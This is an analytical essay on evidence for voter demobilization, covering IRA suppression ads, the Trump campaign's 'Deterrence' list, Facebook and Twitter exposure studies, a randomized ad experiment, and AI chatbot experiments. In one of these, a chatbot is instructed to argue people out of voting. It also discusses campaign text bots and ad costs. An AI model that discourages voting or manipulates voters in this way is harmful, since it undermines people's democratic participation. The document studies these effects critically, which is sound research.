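The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was a Kremlin-backed company in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans on social media. The US Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (volume on social media, October 2019) found that the IRA targeted no group more than Black Americans. More than 66% of the IRA's Facebook ads contained a term related to race. Renee DiResta, who led one of the research teams advising the committee, described posts telling Black audiences that they shouldn't vote for Hillary Clinton, that they shouldn't vote at all, or that their votes didn't matter. Phil Howard, who helped lead another team, found that the IRA urged conservatives to support Trump and encouraged other voters to boycott the election, vote for someone other than Clinton, or become cynical about politics.

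The committee wrote only that voter suppression "appears to have been" one of the IRA's goals. It relied partly on an earlier analysis by Young Mie Kim, so its report and Kim's 2026 study are not fully independent evidence of what the Russians intended. The committee also considered paid advertising a minor part of the operation. The IRA spent about $100,000 on ads over two years, while its running costs were about $1.25 million a month. It bought nearly 3,400 Facebook and Instagram ads but wrote more than 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets. A study of ads alone therefore misses most of what the IRA published.

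The evidence about the Trump campaign comes from a database that the British broadcaster Channel 4 News obtained in 2020. Rabkin, Basnett and colleagues, in *Revealed*, report that an algorithm sorted millions of voters in 16 battleground states into eight categories, one named "Deterrence". It put 3.5 million Black Americans in that category. Black people made up 32% of Georgia's population but 61% of the category there, and 5.4% of Wisconsin's population but 17% of the category there. The campaign's chief data scientist later described the people in the "Deterrence" category as those the campaign hoped "don't show up to vote".

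The campaign denied trying to keep anyone at home. In the Miami Herald's *How the Trump campaign used big data to deter Miami-Dade's Black communities*, a campaign spokesman calls the allegation "nonsense" and says every ad aimed to win supporters for Trump. According to the Washington Post's *Cambridge Analytica and the RNC suppressed Black voters in 2016* (2020), an aide who handled data in 2016 said the campaign never used the material. However, shortly before the election, an unnamed senior campaign official told Bloomberg about a "voter suppression operation". Channel 4 also saw a Cambridge Analytica document describing $55,000 spent in Georgia to show Black voters a video attacking Clinton.

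Nobody outside Facebook and the campaign can settle the matter by looking at the ads, because many were "dark posts", which only selected people received and which could vanish when the campaign stopped paying. The database shows that the category existed and who was in it, but not what those people saw.

The Miami Herald found that turnout fell between 2012 and 2016 by 8.2 percentage points among Black voters marked for deterrence and by 6.9 points among Black voters overall. The second figure includes the marked voters, so the comparison understates the difference between marked and unmarked Black voters. If half of the Black voters were marked, as in Miami-Dade County, turnout among the rest fell by about 5.6 points, 2.6 points less than among those marked.

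That gap doesn't measure the effect of the ads. The campaign had a separate category for Clinton supporters who were unlikely to vote, so the deterrence list presumably held people who usually did. Their turnout could fall much further than that of people who had already stayed home in 2012. The algorithm was also meant to find wavering supporters. If it did, their turnout would have dropped more than other people's even without the ads.

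### Following the ads that people saw

To connect ads with votes, researchers need to know who saw the ads. Kim and colleagues found this out without help from Facebook or the campaigns. They recruited about 13,500 American adults through a survey firm. The participants installed an app that recognized ads as an ad blocker does, but copied them instead of hiding them. The app ran from 28 September 2016 to election day, 8 November. Of the participants, 10,441 also completed a survey about their background and politics. Two firms then matched participants to state voter files using their names, birth dates and addresses, and returned the voting records to the researchers without those details.

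The team identified 59,771 suppression ads by searching for terms common in known Russian examples, and human coders checked the results. The ads fell into four types: calls for a boycott, deception, promotion of third-party candidates, and attacks on a candidate aimed at that candidate's likely supporters. These categories are broad enough to include ads that don't lower turnout even when they succeed, since someone who switches from Clinton to a third-party candidate still votes. None of the sponsors had reported their activity to the federal election or tax authorities. Kim told The Badger Herald, a student newspaper, that 17% of the campaigns in the study were connected to Russian operations, so the results mostly concern other sponsors.

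Barncard reports in *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities* that the non-White users whom the ads mainly targeted received four times as many ads as their White neighbours, and nearly ten times as many as White people in White-majority counties outside the battleground states. A disparity remained when the researchers accounted for income, education and party. This is the study's firmest finding because it requires only a record of which users saw the ads.

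The finding about turnout depends on more assumptions. Among the roughly 8,500 people in that analysis, 65.89% of those who had seen a suppression ad voted, compared with 67.75% of similar people who had not. The difference is 1.86 percentage points, almost the same as Brady and McNulty's estimate for the merged precincts in Los Angeles. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 3.2 points.

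### How the researchers made the groups comparable

People who saw the ads differed from people who didn't, so Kim and colleagues adjusted the comparison with a method called entropy balancing. Suppose 40% of the exposed people are non-White but only 20% of the unexposed people are. If each non-White person in the unexposed group counts as two people, and each White person counts as three-quarters of one, that group also becomes 40% non-White. Entropy balancing finds weights that do this for many characteristics at once while keeping the weights as even as possible. The team balanced 35 characteristics, including race, income, education, ideology, candidate preference and past voting.

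They also tried a stricter method, comparing only people who were identical on all 35. The gap grew to 5.7 points, but few such pairs exist, so this estimate is less reliable. In 2020 Kim had given the Miami Herald a preliminary figure of 3%. The size of the result therefore depends considerably on the method of analysis.

Weighting can't balance a characteristic that nobody measured. Advertisers can choose who sees an ad based on what users do, which weakens Kim and colleagues' argument that ads avoid one common problem because users don't choose which ads they see. The IRA selected people through Facebook's interest categories, such as "Martin Luther King, Jr.", and Facebook inferred such interests from people's activity on the site. Two Black Democrats might give the same survey answers even though one had spent the summer reading posts about how both parties had failed her. The one who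 had read the posts would be more likely to receive a boycott ad and also more likely to stay at home without one.

To test for this, the researchers calculated how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to explain the gap, and judged one that strong unlikely. They also checked whether seeing the ads in 2016 was associated with voting less in 2012, which the ads could not have caused, and reported that their results passed this check. That makes a long-standing difference between the groups less likely, but it does less to rule out the possibility that some people voted in 2012 and became disillusioned in 2016 for other reasons.

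The unexposed group combined people who had seen other political ads with people who had seen none. When the researchers compared the exposed people with each group separately, neither difference was statistically significant. An effect may still exist, since smaller groups give less precise results. But people who saw ordinary political ads voted more, and campaigns tend to advertise to people they expect to vote, so part of the 1.86-point gap may reflect unusually high turnout in the comparison group.

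Some of the voting data are also estimates. A voter file shows who voted, but a participant who doesn't appear in it may have stayed at home, moved house or registered under a slightly different name. Kim and colleagues used a statistical model to fill in these cases. Their result implies a margin of error of about 1.3 points, whereas 8,500 yes-or-no records would give about 2. The margin is probably smaller because the model supplied estimated chances of voting for many people. If so, the true margin of error is wider than the reported one, and the average effect may not be distinguishable from zero.

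### Did the ads cost 4.7 million votes?

Kim and colleagues write that the 1.86-point difference "amounts to approximately 4.7 million fewer votes nationally". Barncard presents this as the number of people the ads may have kept from voting. The Census Bureau put the adult population in 2016 at 244.8 million, and 1.86% of that is 4.6 million. To reach the published figure, one has to apply the difference to practically every adult in the country, including non-citizens and others who could not vote, as if they had all seen a suppression ad.

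Another sign of this method is that the same passage converts Clinton's lead of about 2% in the popular vote into 4.9 million votes, which is 2% of all adults. Her actual lead was about 2.9 million votes, because many adults did not vote.

A proper estimate would multiply the effect by the number of people who saw the ads, but the paper doesn't report what share of adults saw them. The loss would be about 2.3 million votes if half of adults did, and about 1.1 million if a quarter did. Both figures assume that the ads caused the whole gap.

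Even so, a much smaller total could matter in a close state. Suppose a quarter of a state's adults saw the ads, 65% of adults normally vote, and everyone the ads kept at home would have chosen Clinton. Her margin would shrink by about 0.7 points. Trump won Michigan by 0.27 points, Pennsylvania by 0.72 and Wisconsin by 0.77, and Clinton needed all three. If one in five of those missing voters would have backed Trump, her margin would shrink by only 0.4 points. Whether the ads could have decided the election depends on how many people saw them, whom they discouraged, and whether the association is causal.

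### The 14-point gap

In their media brief, Kim and colleagues report a "far more severe" effect on the people whom the ads targeted most, non-White voters in mostly non-White counties of battleground states. Turnout in this group was 14.2 points lower than among "their counterparts", White people in mostly White counties outside the battleground states who had seen no suppression ads. In Census data, turnout among all non-White Americans in 2016 was about 12 points lower than among White Americans, so a gap of roughly this size could exist even if the ads had no effect.

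The relevant comparison is between exposed and unexposed people within the targeted group. Kim and colleagues estimate an even larger fall in turnout for this comparison, 17.3 points, but they warn that some of their subgroup estimates are imprecise. This figure is also hard to reconcile with the 14.2-point gap between exposed people in the targeted group and their White counterparts. Together, the two figures imply that unexposed people in the targeted group had turnout about 3 points higher than those White counterparts, the reverse of the national pattern. The unexposed group may have been small and unusual, or the two estimates may come from models that aren't comparable.

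An effect of 17 points would also be more than nine times the average effect, and it would have come from a modest number of ads. If the total of 59,771 counts every time an ad appeared, participants saw about six ads each on average. Targeted people saw more, and a message that exploits long-standing distrust may work unusually well on them, but this study can't measure how well.

Kim told The Badger Herald that the study was a "smoking gun" that "closes and ends the discussion". But the paper calls the average effect marginal and notes that observational data can support only limited conclusions about cause.

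### Withholding ads from 288,000 voters

A randomized experiment avoids the problem of unmeasured differences. Acronym, a left-leaning American non-profit, ran one during the 2020 presidential election by withholding its ads from a random group of voters. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) analysed the results in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*. Acronym spent $8.9 million over eight months on ads in five battleground states, most of them attacking Trump or supporting Joe Biden. The analysis covered 1,711,547 people whom Acronym tried to reach and 287,735 from whom it withheld the ads. The researchers used official records to see who had voted.

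Acronym targeted people in the political middle who knew little about politics. The people it reached saw its ads an average of 754 times. Earlier experiments had usually tested small amounts of advertising, an approach one pollster compared to testing whether potato chips are unhealthy by giving people a single chip.

The campaign changed overall turnout by −0.06 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to +0.17. The researchers also divided people by a score predicting their support for Trump. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among those who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump.

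The fall among Trump leaners is the relevant result for demobilization, but it is uncertain. Its standard error was also 0.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of about 0.9 points to a rise of about 0.3. The 0.7-point difference between the two sides was narrowly statistically significant. The researchers had planned to divide people by party registration, which was missing for 72% of them. They switched to the Trump score after seeing early voting data, but before seeing final turnout.

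Facebook could identify only about 60% of the people on Acronym's list. If the ads affected only those people, turnout among the Trump leaners they reached fell by about 0.5 percentage points. At $4.46 per person reached, Acronym would have spent about $900 on ads for every Trump leaner they kept from voting. The cost could be much higher, since the data are also consistent with no effect.

Aggarwal and colleagues call it "implausible" that Russia's small spending on Facebook ads could have changed turnout enough to decide the 2016 election. Their results can be used to check this. At Acronym's prices, the IRA's $100,000 would have bought the same amount of advertising for about 22,000 people, and a 0.5-point drop in turnout would have meant about 110 fewer voters. This calculation covers only paid ads, but the IRA relied mainly on free posts.

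Acronym lost part of its records, so the analysis leaves out everyone over 55 and people likely to have a college degree. The ads also ran during a presidential race that almost everyone was already following, and 2020 may have been unusual because of the pandemic. The researchers think effects in other elections might be larger, but by single percentage points, "not three or five".

Acronym's ads also differed from a boycott message in that they didn't tell anyone to stay at home and didn't come from someone posing as a member of the reader's community. But ads that attack Trump and reach people who lean towards him match one of the four types of message in the 2016 study. They also test Krupnikov's argument that attacks on a candidate discourage voters who have already chosen that candidate. The best available estimate is that this type of message lowers turnout by less than one percentage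 point.

Kim and colleagues cite the Acronym experiment to support their view that averages hide effects on particular groups. It does support that view, but it also shows that a randomized experiment can measure such effects, which were small in this case.

### Russian accounts on Twitter

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, looked for effects of the IRA's unpaid posts. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users repeatedly during the 2016 campaign and counted the IRA posts that appeared in their timelines. In the last month, users had an average of about four IRA posts a day, compared with 106 posts from national news media and 35 from politicians. Most of the IRA posts reached people through retweets by ordinary accounts. The average is misleading because 10% of users accounted for 98% of the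 exposure.

The researchers found no meaningful relationship between seeing these posts and changes in people's opinions or voting. One of their measures could have detected discouragement. They scored people +1 if they had preferred Clinton in April but then voted for Trump, voted for a third party or stayed home, −1 if they had moved away from Trump in the corresponding ways, and 0 otherwise. If the IRA had driven voters away from Clinton, people who saw more of its posts should have had higher scores. The estimated relationship was slightly in the opposite direction, but indistinguishable from zero.

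This is weak evidence about demobilization. The measure doesn't distinguish a Clinton supporter who stays home from one who switches to Trump, so it can't isolate turnout. More importantly, strong Republicans saw about nine times as many IRA posts as Democrats or independents did, so the people who might have abandoned Clinton saw few of them. The researchers also counted all IRA posts together, whether or not they discouraged voting, and they caution that the relationships they measured may not be causal.

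Kim and colleagues object that studies like this one only presume that people saw the posts, for example because they followed the accounts. This objection only partly applies to Eady and colleagues, who also counted retweets in people's timelines. A post in a timeline may go unread, but so may an ad that an app has recorded. The more serious limitation is that the IRA aimed its suppression messages at Black Americans, largely on Facebook and Instagram. A study of Twitter users in which strong Republicans had most of the exposure could easily miss the effect of those messages.

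### How large an effect the evidence allows

Despite their different headline results, the Facebook study and the Acronym experiment are both compatible with a fall in turnout of about 0.5 to 1.5 points. For Trump leaners whom Acronym actually reached, the data allow a fall of up to about 1.5 points. The Facebook study's confidence interval starts at a fall of about 0.5 points, or a smaller one if the filled-in voting records make the interval look too precise. Keane and Nickerson found a 1.2-point drop in a randomized mailing to young Latinos, which is within the same range but could have been luck.

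The studies' designs support claims of different strengths. The Acronym experiment can support a causal claim about attack ads in a presidential race, and it makes a large effect on Trump leaners unlikely. The 2016 study can show that people who saw suppression ads voted slightly less, but the ads could have caused anywhere from none to all of that gap. The Twitter study doesn't estimate turnout. The randomized evidence here doesn't support effects of 14 or 17 points, but it also doesn't rule them out for a boycott message that appears to come from the reader's own community.

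Measuring a one-point effect directly would take a large experiment. If 65% of people normally vote, researchers would need about 36,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 64%, or fewer if they adjusted for past voting. Detecting a 0.3-point fall would take nearly 400,000 per group. Researchers also couldn't ethically send boycott messages to random voters in a real election. Acronym's method avoids that problem, because the ads were going out anyway and the experiment only withheld them from some people. A platform could do the same with lawful ads that urge people to abstain, and compare the official voting records of the two groups.

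## What experiments with AI chatbots show

Experiments with AI chatbots avoid the main weakness of the 2016 ad study because researchers randomly assign each person to a conversation. Most have tested whether AI changes opinions. Only one large experiment appears to have used a chatbot instructed to talk people out of voting, and that chatbot had a second task at the same time.

### The instruction to discourage

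Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, recruited 2,306 Americans about two months before the 2024 presidential election. Participants used one scale from 0 to 100 to rate their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, and another to rate how likely they were to vote. Each then had a three-round conversation with a chatbot randomly assigned to support either Harris or Trump.

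The chatbot had two goals. The first was to move the participant towards its candidate. The second was to make participants who already preferred that candidate more likely to vote, and those who preferred the other candidate less likely to. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* called the second goal voter suppression.

The prompt suggested several reasons for abstaining, which match terms in the calculus of voting. One was that voting takes effort (C) and a single vote has only a small chance (p) of mattering. The others targeted duty (D) by presenting abstention as a protest or as the responsible choice for someone who is torn or poorly informed. The chatbot also received each participant's preferred candidate, stated chance of voting and most important issue, so it could adapt its arguments.

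### What happened to voting intentions

Encouragement seemed to work. Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot raised their stated chance of voting by 2.64 points on average, and Harris supporters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot raised theirs by 2.37. Among people the chatbot was meant to discourage, the stated chance of voting also rose, by averages of 0.41 and 0.23 points, but neither change differed reliably from zero.

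The paper's supplement lists the 0.41 for Harris supporters and the 0.23 for Trump supporters, but its other figures suggest the reverse. After the conversations, Trump supporters who had talked with the pro-Trump chatbot were 2.21 points more likely to say they would vote than those who had talked with the pro-Harris one. Subtracting 0.41 from 2.64 gives 2.23, which is close to that gap, while subtracting 0.23 gives 2.41. The same check for Harris supporters, whose gap was 2.13 points, also suggests that the two figures are swapped. Discouragement had no detectable effect on either group, regardless of which figure belongs to which group.

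According to 404 Media, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, so participants were not simply ignoring it. The same conversations barely changed how likely these voters said they were to vote.

The estimates are fairly precise. The lower ends of the two 95% confidence intervals are −0.41 and −0.74, so an average fall of more than about 0.7 points from before to after the conversation is unlikely. If people's answers matched their real chances of voting, a fall of half a point would still be possible, which is about the size of the effect the field evidence suggests.

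### What the result could hide

No one in the US experiment had a neutral conversation, so the before-to-after change in people's stated chance of voting doesn't isolate the effect of discouragement. If discussing the election for several minutes raised anyone's stated chance by one point, and hearing reasons to abstain lowered it by one point, the average would not change, even though the discouragement had worked.

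Trump supporters were randomly assigned to a chatbot that either encouraged them to vote or discouraged them from voting. Unless encouragement backfired, the gap between the two groups is a rough upper limit on the effect of discouragement. That gap was 2.21 points, with a confidence interval extending to 3.5 points. The gap also includes the effect of the arguments about the candidates. Every participant who heard reasons to abstain was supposed to hear a case for the candidate they opposed as well, which alone could have lowered turnout by making the two candidates seem closer.

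At least half of each candidate's supporters had put their chance of voting at 100 before the conversation, and their answers contain the only hint that discouragement had an effect. In this group, those whom the chatbot discouraged ended up lower than those whom it encouraged, by 0.80 points for Trump supporters and 0.53 for Harris supporters. Since no one could rise above 100, the discouraged groups must have fallen by at least those amounts.

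Scores are likely to fall slightly even if the chatbot discourages no one. A person who is almost certain to vote might answer 100 the first time and 97 the second, but can't go above 100. Statisticians call this drift away from extreme scores regression to the mean, and Lin and colleagues use it to explain similar falls in their later experiment in Poland. In Canada, the scores of some supporters of the Liberal leader Mark Carney started at 100 and fell by 1.23 points after they talked with a chatbot that had encouraged them to vote. The hint of discouragement in the US results may therefore be only this drift, which encouragement happened to reduce.

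A scale that stops at 100 can also miss real losses in motivation. The voter described earlier, who votes out of duty, had a net reward of $5.08. If a chatbot weakened her sense of duty enough to cut that reward to $1, she would still intend to vote and could truthfully answer 100 again. But a delay that cost her $2 would now keep her at home, which it would not have done before the conversation.

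Participants also said what they would do if the election were held that day, and the options included abstaining in protest and abstaining for other reasons. The pro-Harris chatbot raised the share choosing Harris by about 2.1 points, and the reported differences between groups imply that it lowered Trump's share by about 0.8 points. The pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by about 1.4 points and lowered Harris's by about 0.9. In both cases the candidates' combined share rose, so fewer people chose the other options, which included abstaining and voting for a third party. This is only a rough check for new abstainers, because the totals combine people the chatbot encouraged with people it discouraged and so could hide some, but they show no sign of any.

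### Did the chatbot really try?

The lack of an effect would mean little if the chatbot had hardly tried to discourage anyone from voting. Lin and colleagues published two sample replies from the US experiment. In one, the pro-Trump chatbot tells a participant interested in the Supreme Court that it will explore why their vote might not affect the outcome, but then discusses Trump's judicial appointments and never explains why. In the other, the pro-Harris chatbot answers someone worried about immigration, probably a Trump supporter, and gives no reason not to vote. Two replies out of nearly 7,000 can't show what was typical, but neither looks like a serious attempt to discourage voting.

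The researchers did not measure how much the chatbot tried to discourage people from voting. They had two AI models check every conversation for 27 persuasion strategies. One was an explicit call to vote for or against a candidate, but none covered reasons to abstain. Counting those reasons in each transcript would show whether the chatbot had followed its instructions. The researchers withheld the transcripts because others could use them to train more persuasive models, according to the peer review file, which uses the paper's earlier title, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. Other researchers can apply for access.

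Refusal is a less likely explanation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in August 2025, and the models agreed to persuade in every conversation. However, they were asked to argue for immigration or against the minimum wage, and a model might be more likely to refuse to argue against voting. It might also agree but make only a weak case, as the reply about the Supreme Court suggests.

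Even if the chatbot had followed its prompt fully, the experiment would have tested only a mild kind of discouragement. The prompt told it to be positive, respectful and fact-based, which ruled out threats, disgust and false instructions. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the researchers had told them it was neutral. None of them saw a call to boycott from someone who seemed to belong to their own community, the kind of message the Russian accounts used in 2016.

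The researchers also recorded what people said about voting, not whether they voted. Someone who has just answered 100 may give a similar answer a few minutes later to seem consistent. Official voting records would not have completely solved this problem, because the debriefing could have undone any discouragement before election day. In it, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had tried to change their interest in voting and reminded them that voting is an important right, which was a sensible protection.

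### Why the researchers dropped the instruction

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment before the 2025 national elections in Canada, with 1,530 people, and Poland, with 2,118. The chatbots still encouraged their own candidate's supporters to vote, but they now had to argue for that candidate to the other side's supporters without changing how likely those supporters were to vote.

According to the review file, the researchers had a practical reason for the change. They had expected that persuading opponents and discouraging them at the same time would affect votes the most, but they came to suspect that the combination was counterproductive. Two reviewers, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, had pointed out that it could create a mixed message. A Harris supporter would hear both that Trump was the better candidate and that she shouldn't vote. If the first argument won her over, the second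 would discourage her from voting for him.

The Canadian and Polish chatbots shifted the voting choices of people who had not supported the chatbot's candidate by about 10 points, compared with about 2 in the United States. Dropping the instruction may have made the chatbots more persuasive, but the countries also differed in other ways. Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans already knew a great deal about Trump, and that votes may be easier to change where there are more than two parties.

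The later experiments also allow an indirect test for discouragement. In the United States, supporters whom a chatbot encouraged ended up about 2 points above those whom it discouraged, in both parties. The Canadian and Polish experiments instead compared people whom the chatbot encouraged with people whose turnout it was not meant to affect. Under the standard prompt, supporters of the Polish candidate Rafał Trzaskowski were the only one of four groups to show a clear gap, at 4.4 points. If encouragement does little by itself, discouragement may have produced part of the American gap. But the Canadian and Polish estimates are so imprecise that a gap of just under 2 points would fit all four groups, in which case encouragement alone could explain the American results.

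### Conversations that lead to action

The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, described earlier, measured what people did. The two studies involved 14,779 people and ten petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. A control group talked with the AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

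The finding that effects on support and effects on signing were uncorrelated is based on only 15 versions of the conversation in the first study and eight persuasion strategies in the second. The correlations were 0.05 and 0.18, but such small numbers make these estimates very uncertain. Standard confidence intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 and from −0.6 to 0.8, respectively, so a moderate correlation is still possible.

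Prompts that told the AI to provide facts about the issue offer better evidence that attitudes and actions respond to different things. In the first study, such a prompt moved support almost three times as much as other prompts did, but raised signing by about the same amount. In the second, the factual strategy changed attitudes the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the AI combine several methods. Versions that people felt they had learned more from also changed attitudes more, but did not produce more signatures.

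In the American experiment, Lin and colleagues' chatbot had to rely on facts, and their Canadian and Polish experiments confirmed that facts drove much of its influence on preferences. If facts are better at changing opinions than behaviour, the American experiment was a weak test of whether AI can keep people from voting. It still provides some evidence, since even the factual strategy produced many extra signatures.

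In Lin and colleagues' American results, the chatbot changed preferences mainly among opponents of the candidate it promoted and raised the intention to vote mainly among that candidate's supporters. The petition studies show the same division between audiences.

The petition studies don't show that a chatbot could prevent 20 signatures per hundred conversations. In those studies, the AI encouraged people who agreed with the cause but had not acted, and the form appeared as soon as the conversation ended. A chatbot that discouraged signing would have to stop people who would have signed without encouragement, and they may be more committed. Voters may also have decided to vote long before the conversation, and they have weeks afterwards to recover their motivation.

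Every persuasive version in both studies encouraged people to sign, so neither study tested discouragement. One strategy gave evidence that individual actions add up to results, which is the opposite of a futility message. It increased signing, but so did the other seven, so the experiment doesn't show that people signed because they believed they could make a difference. Researchers could use the same design to test discouragement by adding a group whose chatbot argues against signing, and they could offer the petition again after the debriefing.

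Signing a petition also takes little effort. In the first study, Hackenburg and colleagues included a more tedious task, which let people raise money for the organization behind the petition by clicking up to 100 times. The conversations increased the average by only 2.3 clicks, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. Participants were also paid to talk with the AI, for about seven minutes on average, and few people would talk with a campaign's chatbot for that long without being paid.

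### Neutral voter guides

The American study lacked a control group, so it could have missed a discouraging effect if ordinary conversations about an election make people much more likely to vote. Experiments with neutral chatbots provide mixed evidence on whether they do.

Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 campaign. Some used an AI guide based on nonpartisan election data, and others used whatever source of election information they preferred. Those who used the AI guide reported a greater increase in their intention to vote, though the summary doesn't give the size of the difference.

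In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave 1,463 Californians either the official voter guide or a chatbot that answered questions from it, and found no significant difference between the groups in how many people later said they had voted. The chatbot did improve accuracy on detailed questions by 18%, and people who could use it for further ballot measures were more likely to explore them. Making information easier to get reduces the effort of voting, but that effort may not have been what decided whether these people voted.

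A third project involved nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 who did not identify with a party. Its chatbot explained the parties' positions on the issues each person cared about. According to Macdonald (2026), understanding of these positions improved by about 13 percentage points, but the researchers found little effect on party preference or intention to vote.

Older tools that match people to parties through questionnaires have had more encouraging results. *The "opinion matching effect" (OME)* cites a combined analysis of 22 studies, covering more than 70,000 users in nine countries, which found that these tools significantly increased turnout. But people who seek out such a tool may already be more interested in voting.

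Two of the three chatbot projects found little or no change in voting, which makes it less likely that a large mobilizing effect hid discouragement in the American experiment. They can't rule this out, because the Stanford and BallotBot experiments compared a chatbot with other sources of information and would not detect a boost that all those sources give. The American participants also wrote, before their conversations, about why their chosen issue mattered to them and to the election, which could itself have made voting seem more worthwhile.

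No published experiment appears to have compared a chatbot meant only to discourage people from acting with a neutral conversation. Recent work still focuses on opinions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested whether warning people beforehand protects them from chatbots that try to change their political attitudes or beliefs. Across two studies with 3,208 participants, warnings reduced the chatbots' influence by nearly half. The studies measured attitudes and beliefs, not the willingness to act on them, so it is unknown whether a warning would also help someone whom a chatbot is telling to stay home.

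## How AI-made discouragement reaches people

Outside an experiment, voters aren't paid to read arguments for staying at home. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it, which a person can do only after receiving it. The effect on an electorate is roughly the share of people who receive the message multiplied by its effect on them. If a conversation would keep one person in 100 at home, but only one in 100 of the people a campaign contacts will have that conversation, the opponent loses one vote for every 10,000 contacts.

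AI greatly lowers the cost of writing, translating and replying, but lowers the cost of getting attention much less. The cloned Biden recording was cheap to make, for example, but a calling company still had to dial thousands of numbers.

### Campaign text bots

A growing number of campaigns used AI to text with voters before the 2026 US midterms. A person usually writes the first text, and the AI takes over if the recipient replies (Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). Convos, which sells such a service, says its bots answer within 30 seconds in any language. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that these bots can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about, and sometimes try to change their minds.

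Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts used a Convos AI bot to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Only about 0.9% of them, just over 10,000 people, replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The bot promoted the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, and did not try to discourage anyone from voting. Taylor won easily, but nobody reported measuring whether the bot contributed.

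Another company, Vector Political, told Javaid that it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every 100 texts. It also said that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts, which would be 0.5–2% of everyone it texts.

At such low reply rates, a bot that discourages people through conversation could hardly affect turnout. To lower turnout by half a percentage point among Wisconsin's 1.1 million recipients, the bot would have had to stop 5,500 people from voting, more than half of those who replied. The first text could have a larger effect, because people can read it without replying. But campaigns sent mass texts long before they had chatbots, and AI mainly helps with the first text by writing more versions of it.

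Texting may also reduce AI's advantage over human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply, while elite debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI to about 51 words and made it wait as long as a human would, it did no better than debaters who had received coaching. Convos tells its clients to keep messages short, but its bots still reply quickly. The experiment limited length and speed together, so it doesn't show whether short messages alone would have the same effect. It also measured opinions, not actions. Facts did less to get people to sign petitions than to change their attitudes, so shortening messages, which leaves room for fewer facts, may weaken them less when the goal is to affect what people do.

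Bots might be more useful for choosing targets, since asking voters about their concerns could reveal which of the opponent's supporters are wavering and why. No campaign appears to have admitted using a bot this way, but that is weak evidence that none has, because the texts are private and the companies say their clients avoid publicity.

Irritation also limits the reach of political texts. A Cleveland voter who gets up to five a day told Javaid that she can't tell who is sending them. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that many voters have begun to ignore such texts. California and North Dakota require campaigns to say in the first message that the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant. This disclosure could put people off, although someone at the startup said some people reply more readily when they know.

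A bot could also accidentally keep people from voting, for example by giving them the wrong polling date. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that campaign chatbots may give voters false information.

### Ads and the price of a vote

Ads can reach people without needing a reply. AI makes it cheaper to produce ads and try out different versions, though advertisers still have to pay platforms to show them. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republicans have used Aaru, a company that simulates groups of voters with AI agents and then polls them. Someone planning to lower turnout could screen hundreds of messages this way before paying to show one, but simulated voters don't vote, so the test wouldn't measure actual turnout. AI-made ads may also put viewers off. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming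 more common* cites research from the political consultants' trade association suggesting that they might backfire.

Chen and colleagues compared the cost of persuading people with a chatbot and with ordinary advertising. In their survey experiments, a chatbot was about as persuasive as a video of a person or a real campaign ad. In the first experiment, the chatbot and the message it was tested against each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later.

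The researchers then bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. Running the AI added 5 cents per conversation, for a total of $3.68. If each conversation raised support by 5 points, gaining one supporter would take 20 conversations and cost about $74. Offering people $1 to talk reduced this cost to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, reduced it to $48.

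The cost estimate for ordinary campaigning is based on YouTube ads that viewers cannot skip, which cost $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents per view. It assumes that an ad has only 1% of its experimental effect in real life, or 0.05 percentage points. An advertiser would then need 2,000 views to gain one supporter, which would cost $100.

The chatbot looks cheaper because Chen and colleagues reduced the ad's effect by 99% and left the chatbot's unchanged, a difference they acknowledge. The 1% they kept for the ad was the lowest estimate among the 12 experts they surveyed, whose median estimate was 14%. If both methods kept 14% of their experimental effect, a supporter would cost about $7 by YouTube ad and $526 by chatbot. People who choose to talk with a chatbot may pay more attention than people waiting for a video, so the chatbot's effect may need a smaller reduction. But the comparison can't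 show which method is cheaper, and its "votes" are survey responses supporting a policy.

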